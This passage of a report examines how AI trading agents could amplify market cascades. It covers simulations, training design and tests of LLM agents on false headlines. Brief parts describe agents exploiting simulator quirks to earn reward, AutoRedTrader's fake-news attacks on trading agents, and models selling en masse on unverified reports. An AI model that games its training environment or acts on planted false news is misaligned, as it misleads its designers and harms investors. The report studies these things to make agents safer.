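Hall called this an extended thought experiment and said that trading firms were being cautious. People already have the same incentive, which is one reason rules against market abuse exist. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took up the idea in an April 2025 report, warning that autonomous programs might learn that volatility is profitable and act to create it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. That October, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank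 saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Les Commons reported for MNI in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech that the Bank of England (2026) lists as part of a workshop on quantitative finance. Hall had already warned of two of the dangers that Jakubowski reports, collusion and greater volatility, in the 2024 speech. The threat to the supply of buyers and sellers was more prominent this time, as Hall had earlier mentioned it mainly as a result of the collusion experiment by Dou and colleagues.

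The simulation and Hall's argument show that an agent that can recognise a cascade will not necessarily trade against it, but neither shows that any real trading program has learned to amplify shocks.

### Agents that must sell whatever they believe

Many investors borrow to buy shares, and lenders limit how much. Suppose a fund buys $500 million of shares with $100 million of its own money and $400 million of borrowed money. Its lender requires the fund's own money to cover at least a fifth of the holding. If the shares fall 2%, they are worth $490 million and the fund has only $90 million of its own, enough to support a holding of $450 million. The lender then makes a *margin call*, a demand that the fund add money or reduce its position. If the fund adds no money, it must sell $40 million of shares, even if the fund is certain that the price will recover.

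A *volatility target* has a similar effect without a lender. The investor chooses how much the value of an account should fluctuate and holds fewer shares when markets become more volatile. If an account with a 12% target reaches an estimated volatility of 16%, the rule cuts its shareholding by a quarter. A *drawdown rule* responds to losses instead, for example by selling half of the shares once the account is 15% below its peak. Both rules protect the investor reasonably well, but neither depends on why prices moved.

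The standard example of forced selling is August 2007. Many hedge funds were then using computer models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Their models were similar, so they held many of the same positions. In the week of 6 August, several suffered losses that were almost impossible according to their models. The trouble barely showed in share indices because the funds' purchases and bets against shares roughly balanced.

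Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week with a simple trading strategy of the same type. Without borrowing, it lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.92% on Friday. They suggested that one large fund had sold its positions quickly, perhaps to meet a margin call elsewhere. Its sales caused losses at funds with similar positions, which then had to reduce their own. Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices because they could not see the funds' accounts, but the quick rebound fits this explanation well. A fund that had identified the problem on Wednesday could profit only if it could afford to hold its positions until Friday.

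### Kohli's simulation of AI advisers

According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment considers what might happen if many AI agents respond to similar information. Kohli's October study, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), suggests that shared risk rules are a bigger danger to the market as a whole than shared views.

Kohli simulated a market of 20 large US shares. Daily changes in their fundamental value came from real share returns between 1990 and 2022, shuffled in blocks. Each client had an agent that formed a view of every share, chose a portfolio, checked its risk daily and traded immediately. Half of the agents followed a volatility target and 30% a drawdown rule. Clients consulted their agents more often after large price moves. The agents' trades moved prices roughly in proportion to the square root of the trades' size. In the main version,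 the agents managed 5% of the market's value.

An agent's view has a part common to all AI models, a part specific to its model provider, and a part specific to the client, which accounts for 40% of the variation. From the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured between models, Kohli took 48% of the rest to be common to all providers. In September 2026 one provider had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use, so two randomly chosen clients had a 66% chance of using the same provider. The correlation between two clients' views is then

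r = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

The effective number of agents can't exceed 1/r, so millions of clients would count as about 2.0 independent investors. If the market were split evenly among a very large number of providers, the figure would rise only to 3.5.

Yet in the simulation, greater concentration did not lead to more market-wide selling. An agent that rates one share poorly usually sells it to buy another, so agents with the same views move money between shares without lowering the market as a whole. A market-wide fall requires many agents to reduce their total holdings at once, and the risk rules make them do this.

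Kohli's main measure is tail liquidation, the five-day fall due to the agents alone that is exceeded in only the worst 1% of five-day periods. It rose from 0.62% of the market's value when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with a similar automated adviser that differed in reviewing each client only once a month. The agents barely changed the market's ordinary volatility, so a regulator watching only volatility would miss this risk.

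Kohli then tested several remedies on the same simulated histories:

| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different risk rules for different agents | −52% (±6) |
| A cap on the agents' share of trading volume under stress | −35% (±4) |
| Spread sales, different rules and a cap together | −63% (±4) |

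The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, and it cut tail liquidation by 59 to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. With sales spread out and rules varied, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days. Varying the rules worked best for volatility targets, because it kept agents from all responding to a rise in volatility in the same way. Spreading out sales worked best for drawdown rules, which otherwise cause large sudden sales.

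Having many providers helped when one of them failed. Kohli gave every agent of the largest provider a false, pessimistic view for five days, and the market fell by up to 1.05%. The same error at one of ten equal providers lowered the market by 0.19%. The number of providers made no difference if the error reached all of them.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points with the combined remedy. In 2008 they made the market's low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and were buying again before the market bottomed.

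Most of this selling isn't a cascade in the strict sense. In Kohli's theory, an initial move grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ). Like the branching ratio, κ measures how strongly reactions feed on each other. It is the fall that the agents' reactions cause in one round, as a fraction of the fall in the round before. Even in a harsher version where every agent had a risk rule and prices reacted more strongly to large trades, κ reached only 0.06, which makes a fall about 6% larger. The agents sold together mainly because they all saw the same rise in volatility, not because they reacted to each other's sales. Teaching them to recognise cascades would therefore have changed little.

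A regulator could watch for such selling with an index that Kohli built from the agents' total trading, market volatility and price impact. In simulated markets not used to fit the index, it explained 56% of the variation in later tail liquidation, while the concentration of providers explained none. Firms could combine their trading totals under encryption, without revealing what any client bought or sold.

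These results come from one simulation by a single independent researcher. The agents follow fixed formulas instead of using language models, and their share of the market is an assumption. Other investors appear only through the price-impact rule, so nobody can sell ahead of the agents or buy when they sell too much. The finding about shared rules is plausible because it fits what happened in August 2007, but the 63% figure could change a lot in a market where others can respond.

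### When informed agents shorten a cascade

The traditional view is that informed traders stabilise prices. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who destabilise a price must, on average, buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually leave the market. On this view, an agent that recognises a cascade of selling can profit by buying the underpriced asset, which helps to end the fall. Hall accepted much of this argument for Val, which would bring prices closer to value in normal times, but worried that a market full of such programs might cope badly with surprises.

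In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, LLM agents with honest information brought prices closer to value, which partly supports the traditional view. But those markets had no trend followers or funds facing margin calls, so the agents had no predictable selling to exploit.

De Long and colleagues answered Friedman that speculators can make money while destabilising the price, at the expense of trend followers who buy high and sell low. Friedman's argument then works only if the trend followers run out of money or change their behaviour. Some will, but new ones may replace them, and an investor with a drawdown rule may accept the losses as the cost of protection.

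In the formula, the overshoot depends on how strongly trend followers sell (β) relative to how strongly other traders buy (α). If the selling is a tenth as strong as the buying, the price overshoots by only 11%. If it is half as strong, the overshoot is 100%. Getting better at recognising cascades helps when it makes agents willing to buy more at a given discount, which raises α, but it does harm when agents mainly use it to sell before the trend followers do.

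The same agent can feed a cascade and then counter it within minutes. In the example of the fund with 400 contracts to sell, an agent gains $4 a contract by selling at the start. When the fund has only 20 left, the agent would gain 20 cents a contract by selling, which trading costs might cancel out. If it expects the price to return to $100, it does much better by buying at that point. An agent with a good estimate of how much forced selling remains may therefore deepen the fall at first and speed up the recovery later.

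To trade against the fall from the start, agents need enough cash to absorb later selling, and owners and lenders who will let them hold their positions until the price recovers. The intermediaries of May 2010 lacked that capacity, so they could not have absorbed the mutual fund's sale even if they had known exactly what was causing the fall. The traditional view is most likely to be right for small cascades in heavily traded assets, and for false reports that will soon be publicly denied and corrected. In a thin market where large investors have borrowed heavily or follow similar risk rules, agents that recognise a cascade early are more likely to make it worse.

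## Training agents to tell the difference

A designer can write an agent's rules by hand, or the agent can learn them from examples of sudden moves. Each example must be labeled with its cause, but historical records rarely give one. Economists do not all agree on the cause of even the 2010 crash.

### Where labels come from

The easiest way to label past price jumps is to match them to news. A program marks a jump as real if a news item appeared at about the same time and as a cascade if none did. Joulin and colleagues found that most jumps have no matching news, so this method would label nearly every example a cascade, including many jumps whose causes the news feed missed. The results of Aubrun and colleagues suggest that labeling jumps by their shape would attribute far more of them to outside events.

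News labels also don't record whether the news was true. They would mark the false White House tweet of 2013 and the false tariff headline of 2025 as real events. Researchers can correct famous cases by hand, but there are few of them, and a language model's training data may include their outcomes.

In a simulated market, the designer sets the causes and so knows every label. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (Byrd, 2019) describes a common design in which the computer fixes each asset's fundamental value in advance and the traders see only noisy readings of it. Rare "megashocks" represent important news. *FinEvo* (2026) changes both the fundamental value and the stream of news that its agents read. Changing only the news would create a false report, and forcing a large sale without changing either would create a crash without news.

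These labels are exact, but they describe only what started a fall. Researchers can run the same market several times to find out how much of the fall came from other agents' reactions.

### Splitting a fall with paired runs

A *paired simulation* repeats a run with the same random numbers and one thing changed. Suppose a simulated company loses a contract that lowers its fundamental value by 3%, and its share price falls by 9%. The method then has five steps:

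1. Record the run with the event and the other agents' reactions.
2. Repeat it with the event but without the reactions.
3. Repeat it with the reactions but without the event.
4. Repeat it with neither.
5. Subtract the falls from one another.

The designer switches off the rules, such as stop-losses and margin calls, that make the other agents respond to price moves. The agents stay in the market because deleting them would leave nobody to trade with.

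| Run | Event | Reactions | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | On | 9% |
| B | Yes | Off | 3% |
| C | No | On | 1% |
| D | No | Off | 0% |

The event alone lowers the price by 3 points (B − D), and reactions lower it by another 6 (A − B). One of those 6 points would have occurred without the event (C − D), so the other 5 come from reactions to it. If agents count as present when they react, the *amplification ratio*, which is the size of a disturbance with the agents present divided by its size without them, is 9/3 = 3.

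The split depends on what the designer removes first. Removing the event from run A reduces the fall by 8 points, because the reactions to the event disappear with it. For an agent deciding whether to sell, 3 points is the more useful label because that loss in value should last. The agent would train on what it could have seen partway through run A, say when the price was down 4%, and learn to estimate the 3 points. Thousands of such runs, with events of different sizes and some with no event, would make a training set.

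*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that suits this method. Each crash starts with a sale of 160 to 240 contracts, and the designer can add, in stages, lasting price impact, market makers' withdrawal and forced sales by a trader using borrowed money. However, the published experiments use only the last two stages, and the simulator provides no examples of true news because fundamental value never changes.

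Paired runs can also measure the effect of a whole group of agents. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, added 400 agents that copied a language model's tendency to sell when prices fall. The added agents deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%, an amplification ratio of about 1.9.

### Why the same seed isn't enough

A starting number, the seed, determines the sequence of random numbers a computer generates. Reusing the seed gives both runs the same sequence, but the same decision can still use a different number in each run. If the event makes one trader use an extra number, every later decision shifts to the next number in the sequence. A trader who bought in one run may then sell in the other for reasons unrelated to the event.

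*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. Giving people a vaccine that does nothing can change who falls ill, because the program uses an extra random number to check whether each vaccine worked. The paper's solution ties each random number to a named decision, such as "trader 7's order at step 40". CrashGym does much the same.

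ABIDES, a market simulator that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) released as free software, gives each agent its own sequence of random numbers. An extra decision by one agent then doesn't change the other agents' numbers, though it can still change that agent's own later numbers.

Good pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. If the fall in each run has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. If pairing gives the two falls a correlation of 0.9, the variance drops to 8 − 2 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.8, so researchers need only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

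Exact pairing is harder with LLM agents because their output is normally partly random. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) fixed the simulation's seed but not the model's, so matched runs could differ even before the event. It treats its results as comparisons that still contain some noise, which averaging over many pairs can reduce.

### What the simulators reproduce

ABIDES can run tens of thousands of agents that communicate with an exchange only through Nasdaq-style messages. These messages can arrive late, so the simulator could reproduce a problem like the delayed SPY prices of 2010. In one experiment, 100 background traders received noisy readings of IBM's actual share price from 30 September 2008, and a single large purchase at 10:00 raised the simulated price for some time afterwards. But the background traders all follow the same basic rule and keep pulling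 the price back towards its historical path, so they are a poor model of a panic.

The training version pauses the market so that a learning program can act. Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues (2021) used it in *ABIDES-Gym* for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. In one task, the program can buy, sell or hold once a minute.

*JAX-LOB* (Frey, Li and colleagues, 2023) speeds up training by running thousands of order books in parallel on a graphics chip. Its agent trained at 550 steps a second, compared with 74 for a conventional version. The training data were real orders replayed in their original sequence. The agent therefore sees realistic markets, including any real cascades in the data, but the historical orders don't change when it trades, so it cannot learn that its own sale might set off other sales. JAX-LOB can also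 accept orders from reactive agents, and some of the same researchers later built *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a system for training many agents together.

In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) modelled the 2010 crash. Their simulated market has fundamental traders, fast and slow momentum traders, noise traders and market makers, who act in steps of a tenth of a second. They tuned it to E-mini data from 3 to 6 May 2010 by matching four features of price changes: how often extreme changes occurred, overall volatility, how changes were related over time, and how their squares were related over time.

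They then added a seller that copied the mutual fund's program. A simulated market maker that reaches its inventory limit stops quoting, sells what it holds and then stops trading for a while, much as some market makers did in 2010. The simulated crash was smaller when fundamental traders acted more often. Its size also depended on the seller's share of trading volume and on the market makers' inventory limits, but raising either could make the crash larger or smaller.

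This model has three weaknesses for training. Its traders never change strategy. It contains only one asset, so an agent can't learn from a gap between the E-mini and SPY, which was probably the best clue available that day. And its fundamental value is a smoothed version of the real price, so if the real price crashed, the model may treat part of the crash as a loss of value, making the labels wrong.

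### Rewarding accuracy as well as profit

In the ABIDES-Gym task, the reward is the change in the value of the agent's cash and shares. An agent can earn this reward without working out why prices are falling, because selling can be profitable after a real default, and so can selling early and buying back lower in a cascade (see the previous section). An agent trained only on profit can therefore learn to join a cascade.

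A *scoring rule* instead rewards the agent for stating an accurate probability that the event is real. The best-known one is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if there was a real event and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event is real | Score if it isn't |
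|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The confident forecast does better if the event is real and much worse if it isn't. If the agent's evidence supports a probability of q, its expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The expected score is lowest when p equals q, so the agent does best by reporting the probability it actually believes. With q at 70%, it can expect a score of 0.25 if it says 90%, 0.22 if it says 60% and 0.21 if it says 70%. It also can't improve its score by pushing the price down, because its selling doesn't change whether a company has defaulted.

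If only 2% of sudden falls have a real cause, an agent that always says 2% gets an average score of 0.0196, which is close to the perfect score of zero. A designer can make the difference easier to learn by using real events in half of the training runs, but must then correct the agent's answers for the lower rate of real events in the market. An answer of 90% from an agent trained this way corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If 2% of falls in the market have a real cause, the corrected odds are 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%.

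An agent with a good forecast still needs a trading rule, such as the selling threshold worked out earlier. To also discourage the agent from deepening crashes, a designer could repeat each run without it and penalize it for any extra fall it caused.

### When the simulator teaches the wrong lesson

Many simulated values are *mean-reverting*, which means they drift back towards a fixed average. In the simplest version that Byrd describes, the value closes a set fraction of the gap to that average at each step. If the fraction is 5%, a drop of 5 points shrinks to about 1.1 points after 30 steps, apart from new random changes. An agent trained there could learn to buy after every sharp fall, because even a real loss of value soon fades. It would then lose heavily on shares in a company that had actually gone bankrupt. The designer can prevent the agent from learning this by making some losses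 permanent.

An agent can also learn quirks of the simulator. In a second task, where the agent had to buy a large block of shares cheaply, Amrouni and colleagues saw spikes in the reward during training and traced them to rare, unrealistic behaviour in the simulated market. An agent could also exploit regular timing. CrashGym's crashes always begin at step 8, when the main market maker's orders also become much thinner, so an agent trained there could predict the crashes by counting steps. In FinEvo, designed shocks normally fall between 12:00 and 13:30 and come with worse trading conditions, so an agent might take a thin order book at lunchtime as evidence of real news. Designers should vary the timing and make order books thin in some runs without news.

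The mix of other agents needs to vary too. *CTMSTOU driven markets* (2022) points out that simulated prices return to fundamental value only if enough traders act on that value. An agent trained only among many such traders would expect quick recoveries and might buy too early in a market with few of them. Training runs should therefore differ in how many agents follow trends, borrow money or use the same model. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), each of 100 traders gets newly drawn settings in every run, including how much volatility makes a market maker withdraw. Training runs should also include copies of the agent itself, since other firms may use the same program.

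With LLM agents, changing the instructions may not produce the intended variety. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated investors five descriptions that ranged from bold to very cautious. In five of six tests, a more cautious description at some point led to larger orders. In one, the average order rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of the investor's wealth. Instructions can still have an effect. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), instructions that changed how strongly AI traders followed price trends also changed how the whole simulated market moved. Cao and colleagues get more reliable control by using the language model to interpret the news and a formula with an explicit caution setting to determine the order.

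### Once the agent changes the market

Even a well-trained agent can become outdated because of its own success. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 sharp falls have a real cause, and that widespread use of the agent prevents 90% of the other 980. Then 118 falls remain, and 17% of them have a real cause. An agent that still assumes that only 2% do would ignore too many real events.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the data that it is about. The natural response is to retrain on the new data, but this changes the market again. They proved that repeated retraining settles if

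ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit. β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the training error, and γ is the error's smallest curvature around its minimum. Retraining settles if the market responds weakly enough to changes in the model.

Consider an agent whose model has one setting, the average rebound it predicts after a sharp fall. Without the agent, prices rebound by 4 points. When the agent predicts a rebound, it buys during the fall, which leaves less of a rebound to come. If each point of predicted rebound removes half a point of actual rebound, a first prediction of 4 leads to a rebound of 2, and the model is retrained to predict 2. With further retraining, the next rebounds are 3, 2.5 and 2.75, and the predictions settle at about 2.67. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε,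 here 0.5, is below 1.

If so many firms use the model that every point it predicts removes 1.5 points, the predictions go from 4 to −2, 7 and −6.5, and never settle. In this example, moving only halfway to the new estimate each time would take the predictions from 4 to 1, 1.75 and 1.56, and they would settle at 1.6.

A settled model is the best one for the data it helps to create, but a different model might create a better market and also predict it more accurately. The proof also assumes an error function with a single minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, repeatedly retrained neural networks on prices that their own trades had changed. Several of the model's measures settled when each round reused the same random disturbances, but kept drifting when each round used fresh data, which real markets always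 supply.

Shimao also found that better forecasting from public records led simulated investors to trade less on their private information. In one model, a measure of how clearly prices reveal private news fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors adopted better AI, and to 2.07 after retraining. In one example, much of the further drop came from investors who kept their old algorithms but retrained them on the new prices. An agent that learned to read other traders' orders before such a change would overestimate how much those orders reveal afterward.

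### What researchers have trained so far

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train an agent directly to tell real events from cascades, though trading firms may do so privately. The closest work either tests agents without training them or trains them for something else. CrashGym tests language models on choosing a remedy for a coming crash, and Shimao's networks learn to forecast what an asset will pay.

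Researchers have studied false news more, but mainly by attacking agents. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes AutoRedTrader, a program that writes fake financial news and refines it based on how an agent reacts. Of its fake news items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

Training an agent on the wording of fabricated stories would probably not be enough to teach it to recognize them. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) found that these stories succeed because they contain the same signs of credibility as real news, and concluded that no filter based only on content can separate the two. Training examples should therefore include where each report came from, so that the agent can learn which channels and sources to trust.

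Designers could take some of these examples from a program like AutoRedTrader and retrain the agent on the fakes that had fooled it. They would also need to include true reports of equally bad news, or the agent might learn to dismiss every alarming headline.

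## Testing single agents and populations

An agent that did well in training may only have learned the quirks of its simulator, so its designer has to test it on new cases. The tests should cover both one agent trading alone and many trading together, because good results in one setting don't guarantee good results in the other.

### Four kinds of test case

A basic test varies two conditions, whether a real event occurs and whether other agents react to price moves, and records what the agent being tested does in each of the four combinations. A paired simulation uses the same combinations to split a price fall into its causes.

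| | Others don't react | Others react |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | The agent should respond to the event | The agent should respond to the lasting loss of value and ignore the rest of the fall |
| No real event | The agent should do nothing | The agent should recognise the cascade |

Some runs with a real event should include a true report of it, and some runs without a real event should include a false report. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by believing every report or by ignoring them all.

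The designer should score each cell separately, because overall accuracy can hide a failure to tell events from cascades. Suppose an agent sells whenever the price has fallen 3%. In 100 runs of each kind, it sells 95 times after an event alone, 100 times when others also react to the event, 90 times in a cascade with no event, and never when nothing happens. If selling is right only after a real event, the agent is right in 305 of 400 runs, or 76%. But when others are reacting, it can barely tell whether there was an event, since the likelihood ratio of its selling with an event versus without one is only 1.1.

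### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed events | The share of runs with a real event in which the agent fails to respond |
| False alarms | The share of runs without a real event in which the agent responds as if there were one |
| Delay | The time from the event to the response, and how far the price moved in between |
| Calibration | How often there was a real event when the agent gave a certain probability |
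| Amplification ratio | The size of the fall with the agents present, divided by its size without them |

Calibration requires the agent to state a probability. If it gives a 70% probability of a real event in each of 200 runs, about 140 of those runs should contain one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, describes a benchmark of prediction-market questions whose answers became known only after the models' training. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made calibration worse. Designers should therefore check an agent's stated probabilities before letting it use them in a selling rule.

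The number of runs limits how much a good result means. An agent that raises no false alarms in 50 runs could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 6%. If it raises none in 300 runs, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. LLM agents also need to be tested several times on each case, because their answers vary. In one study that the survey cites, leading models made the same decision on identical inputs 50 to 96% of the time.

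### Why an agent can pass alone and fail in a crowd

Suppose a test shows that an agent wrongly sells on 1% of false reports, and 400 investors use copies of it. If the copies' errors are independent, each false report makes about four of them sell. If their errors are identical, one false report in 100 makes all 400 sell and the rest have no effect. A test of one agent gives the same score in both cases. Ross and colleagues found similarity between different models, which suggests that using several models would only partly solve the problem of shared errors.

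A single agent also has little effect on the price. In the market that Wang and Saxena simulated, one agent selling 300 shares initially lowers a $100 price by 12 cents. If 400 agents each sold 300 shares at the same instant, the price would drop by $48. A rule that sells after a 3% loss may look prudent in a test of one agent, because one agent's sale is too small to push other agents past their loss limits.

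The survey also describes another collective failure. In lending simulations, every agent passed its own fairness check, but together the agents disadvantaged one group of borrowers.

### How three models responded to a false headline

Wang and Saxena first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash one decision at a time. They wrote 108 market snapshots, one for each combination of nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, three large US stocks and two positions, with or without a headline. The model always held 300 shares, which it had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. The headline was an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model saw every snapshot three times and had to buy, sell or hold.

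With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline instead reported a lower company forecast or the chief executive's resignation. They still mostly sold when the prompt added summaries from analysts and a risk manager's plea to protect capital. Without a headline, that prompt led to sales in only 4 or 5 of 27 cases, so the headline caused most of the sales.

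With the original prompt and no headline, the models behaved very differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

Selling on the headline was sometimes reasonable. If the price hasn't moved yet, an agent that sells on a false report loses only its trading costs, so, like the market maker in the earlier example, it should act even on a report that is probably false. The danger arises when many agents do this at once.

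The models also could not look for a second source, and the test included no true headlines for comparison. The results show how readily the models sell on unverified news, but not whether they can tell true news from false.

### Hoaxes that a model remembers

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, with small changes to some of them: a fake press release about the technology company Emulex in 2000, the false White House tweet of 2013, a fake tweet in the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2022, and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. The Emulex release had cut the company's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

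| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White House tweet, without Obama's name | 2% or less for these two hoaxes combined | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | (see above) | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the White House and Pentagon hoaxes, and 307 of them included a statement that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, which was also false. An agent's caution about one kind of report is therefore poor evidence that it will be cautious about another.

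The White House tweet also provided a way to check whether Gemini was relying on memory. The version in the table replaces Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time. In 98 of its 116 decisions not to sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Some of these answers may reflect only that Obama is no longer president, but memory of the hack is the most likely explanation for the difference. A tester who used only the original tweet would have greatly overestimated Gemini's ability to spot a new hoax.

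Memory can distort tests with real events in the same way, because a model may sell before a crash it has read about. Telling the model to ignore what happened later does not reliably help. The survey describes a model that was given this instruction and still named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019. Removing names is not enough either, since models have worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Invented events, or real ones from after the model's training, are safer.

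### A simulated market with three shocks

To find out what many such agents would do together, Wang and Saxena built a market for one asset with a fixed fundamental value of $100. Each simulated run lasts an hour and moves in steps of one second:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is the price impact of one share, which starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold as the price becomes more volatile. *Value traders* buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell in the same way when it is above. If others sell at a steady rate, the price settles where the value traders buy just as fast, so

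fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as often as a popular open-source trading agent can. The agents' decision times are spread over that interval. The simulation uses the probabilities of buying and selling from the snapshot test to avoid calling a model for every decision.

One of three shocks arrives after ten minutes:

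- A false headline reaches 14 in 15 agents and lowers the price by 0.1% even if no agents are present.
- A seller with no news sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. By the formula this should lower the price by $2.50, and in the simulation it fell 2.6%.
- A larger seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which causes a 9.2% crash, similar in size to the one in 2010.

Fundamental value doesn't change in any of these, so they all test the agents without a real event. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and reused the same random noise to compare runs with and without agents. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

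### How the agents caused and deepened crashes

After the false headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 did so in 30%, and 200 did so in 92%. The other two models' results were within 8 percentage points of these. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, every run had a flash crash.

The 200 agents held 60,000 shares in total, half as many as the smaller seller sold without causing a crash. If the agents that saw the headline had sold at a steady rate over four minutes, the price would have fallen by only about $2.90. But each agent sold all 300 of its shares in one order, and the price impact of each order grew as the market became more volatile. When Wang and Saxena kept λ constant, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes, though 400 still caused one every time.

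DeepSeek agents also made the other two shocks worse, because they sold once they were losing money. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average fall from the smaller sale grew from 2.6% to 6.7%. The outside crash deepened to 17.3%, which gives the amplification ratio of 1.9 mentioned earlier. Gemini agents deepened the crash less, to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect on either shock because they didn't trade on price moves alone.

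The amplification ratio can mislead when the original disturbance is tiny. In the false headline case, 400 DeepSeek agents turned a 0.1% fall into a 9.6% fall, a ratio of 96. They added 9.5 percentage points to that fall and 8.1 to the outside crash, so they did fairly similar damage in both cases. A tester should report both the ratio and the percentage points added.

Some of the results are uncertain because each probability came from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0 to 100%, so the data provide very little information about that case.

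They also checked whether the stored probabilities were a fair substitute for a model. In 15 runs, Luna itself made each agent's decisions during the ten minutes after the headline and received the prices its own sales had produced. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400, as it did with the stored probabilities.

### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. One lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. Another limits an agent to 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

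| Setting | False headline | Smaller sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, halted after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, all three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

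Requiring a second source stopped the headline crash but did nothing about the other shocks, which involved no headline. The requirement also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the 200 that believed the headline were enough to crash the market in 88% of runs. Checking only the source's name would probably not have caught any of the four historical hoaxes, which came through a hacked account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

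The loss limit worked well against the two sales. It was weaker against the headline, because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

What an agent does at its loss limit matters a great deal. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because the agents' stop-losses set one another off. The freeze didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the stop-loss and the freeze in place, the outside crash turned into a collapse in all 150 runs.

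The freeze was the only single control that worked against all three shocks. The exchange's own price bands were much less useful. They never triggered a pause in 300 runs with the headline, because the agents sold over four minutes and the five-minute average price fell along with the market. In the outside crash, pauses limited the fall to 12.9% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which was still deeper than the fall without agents.

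### False halts and true bad news

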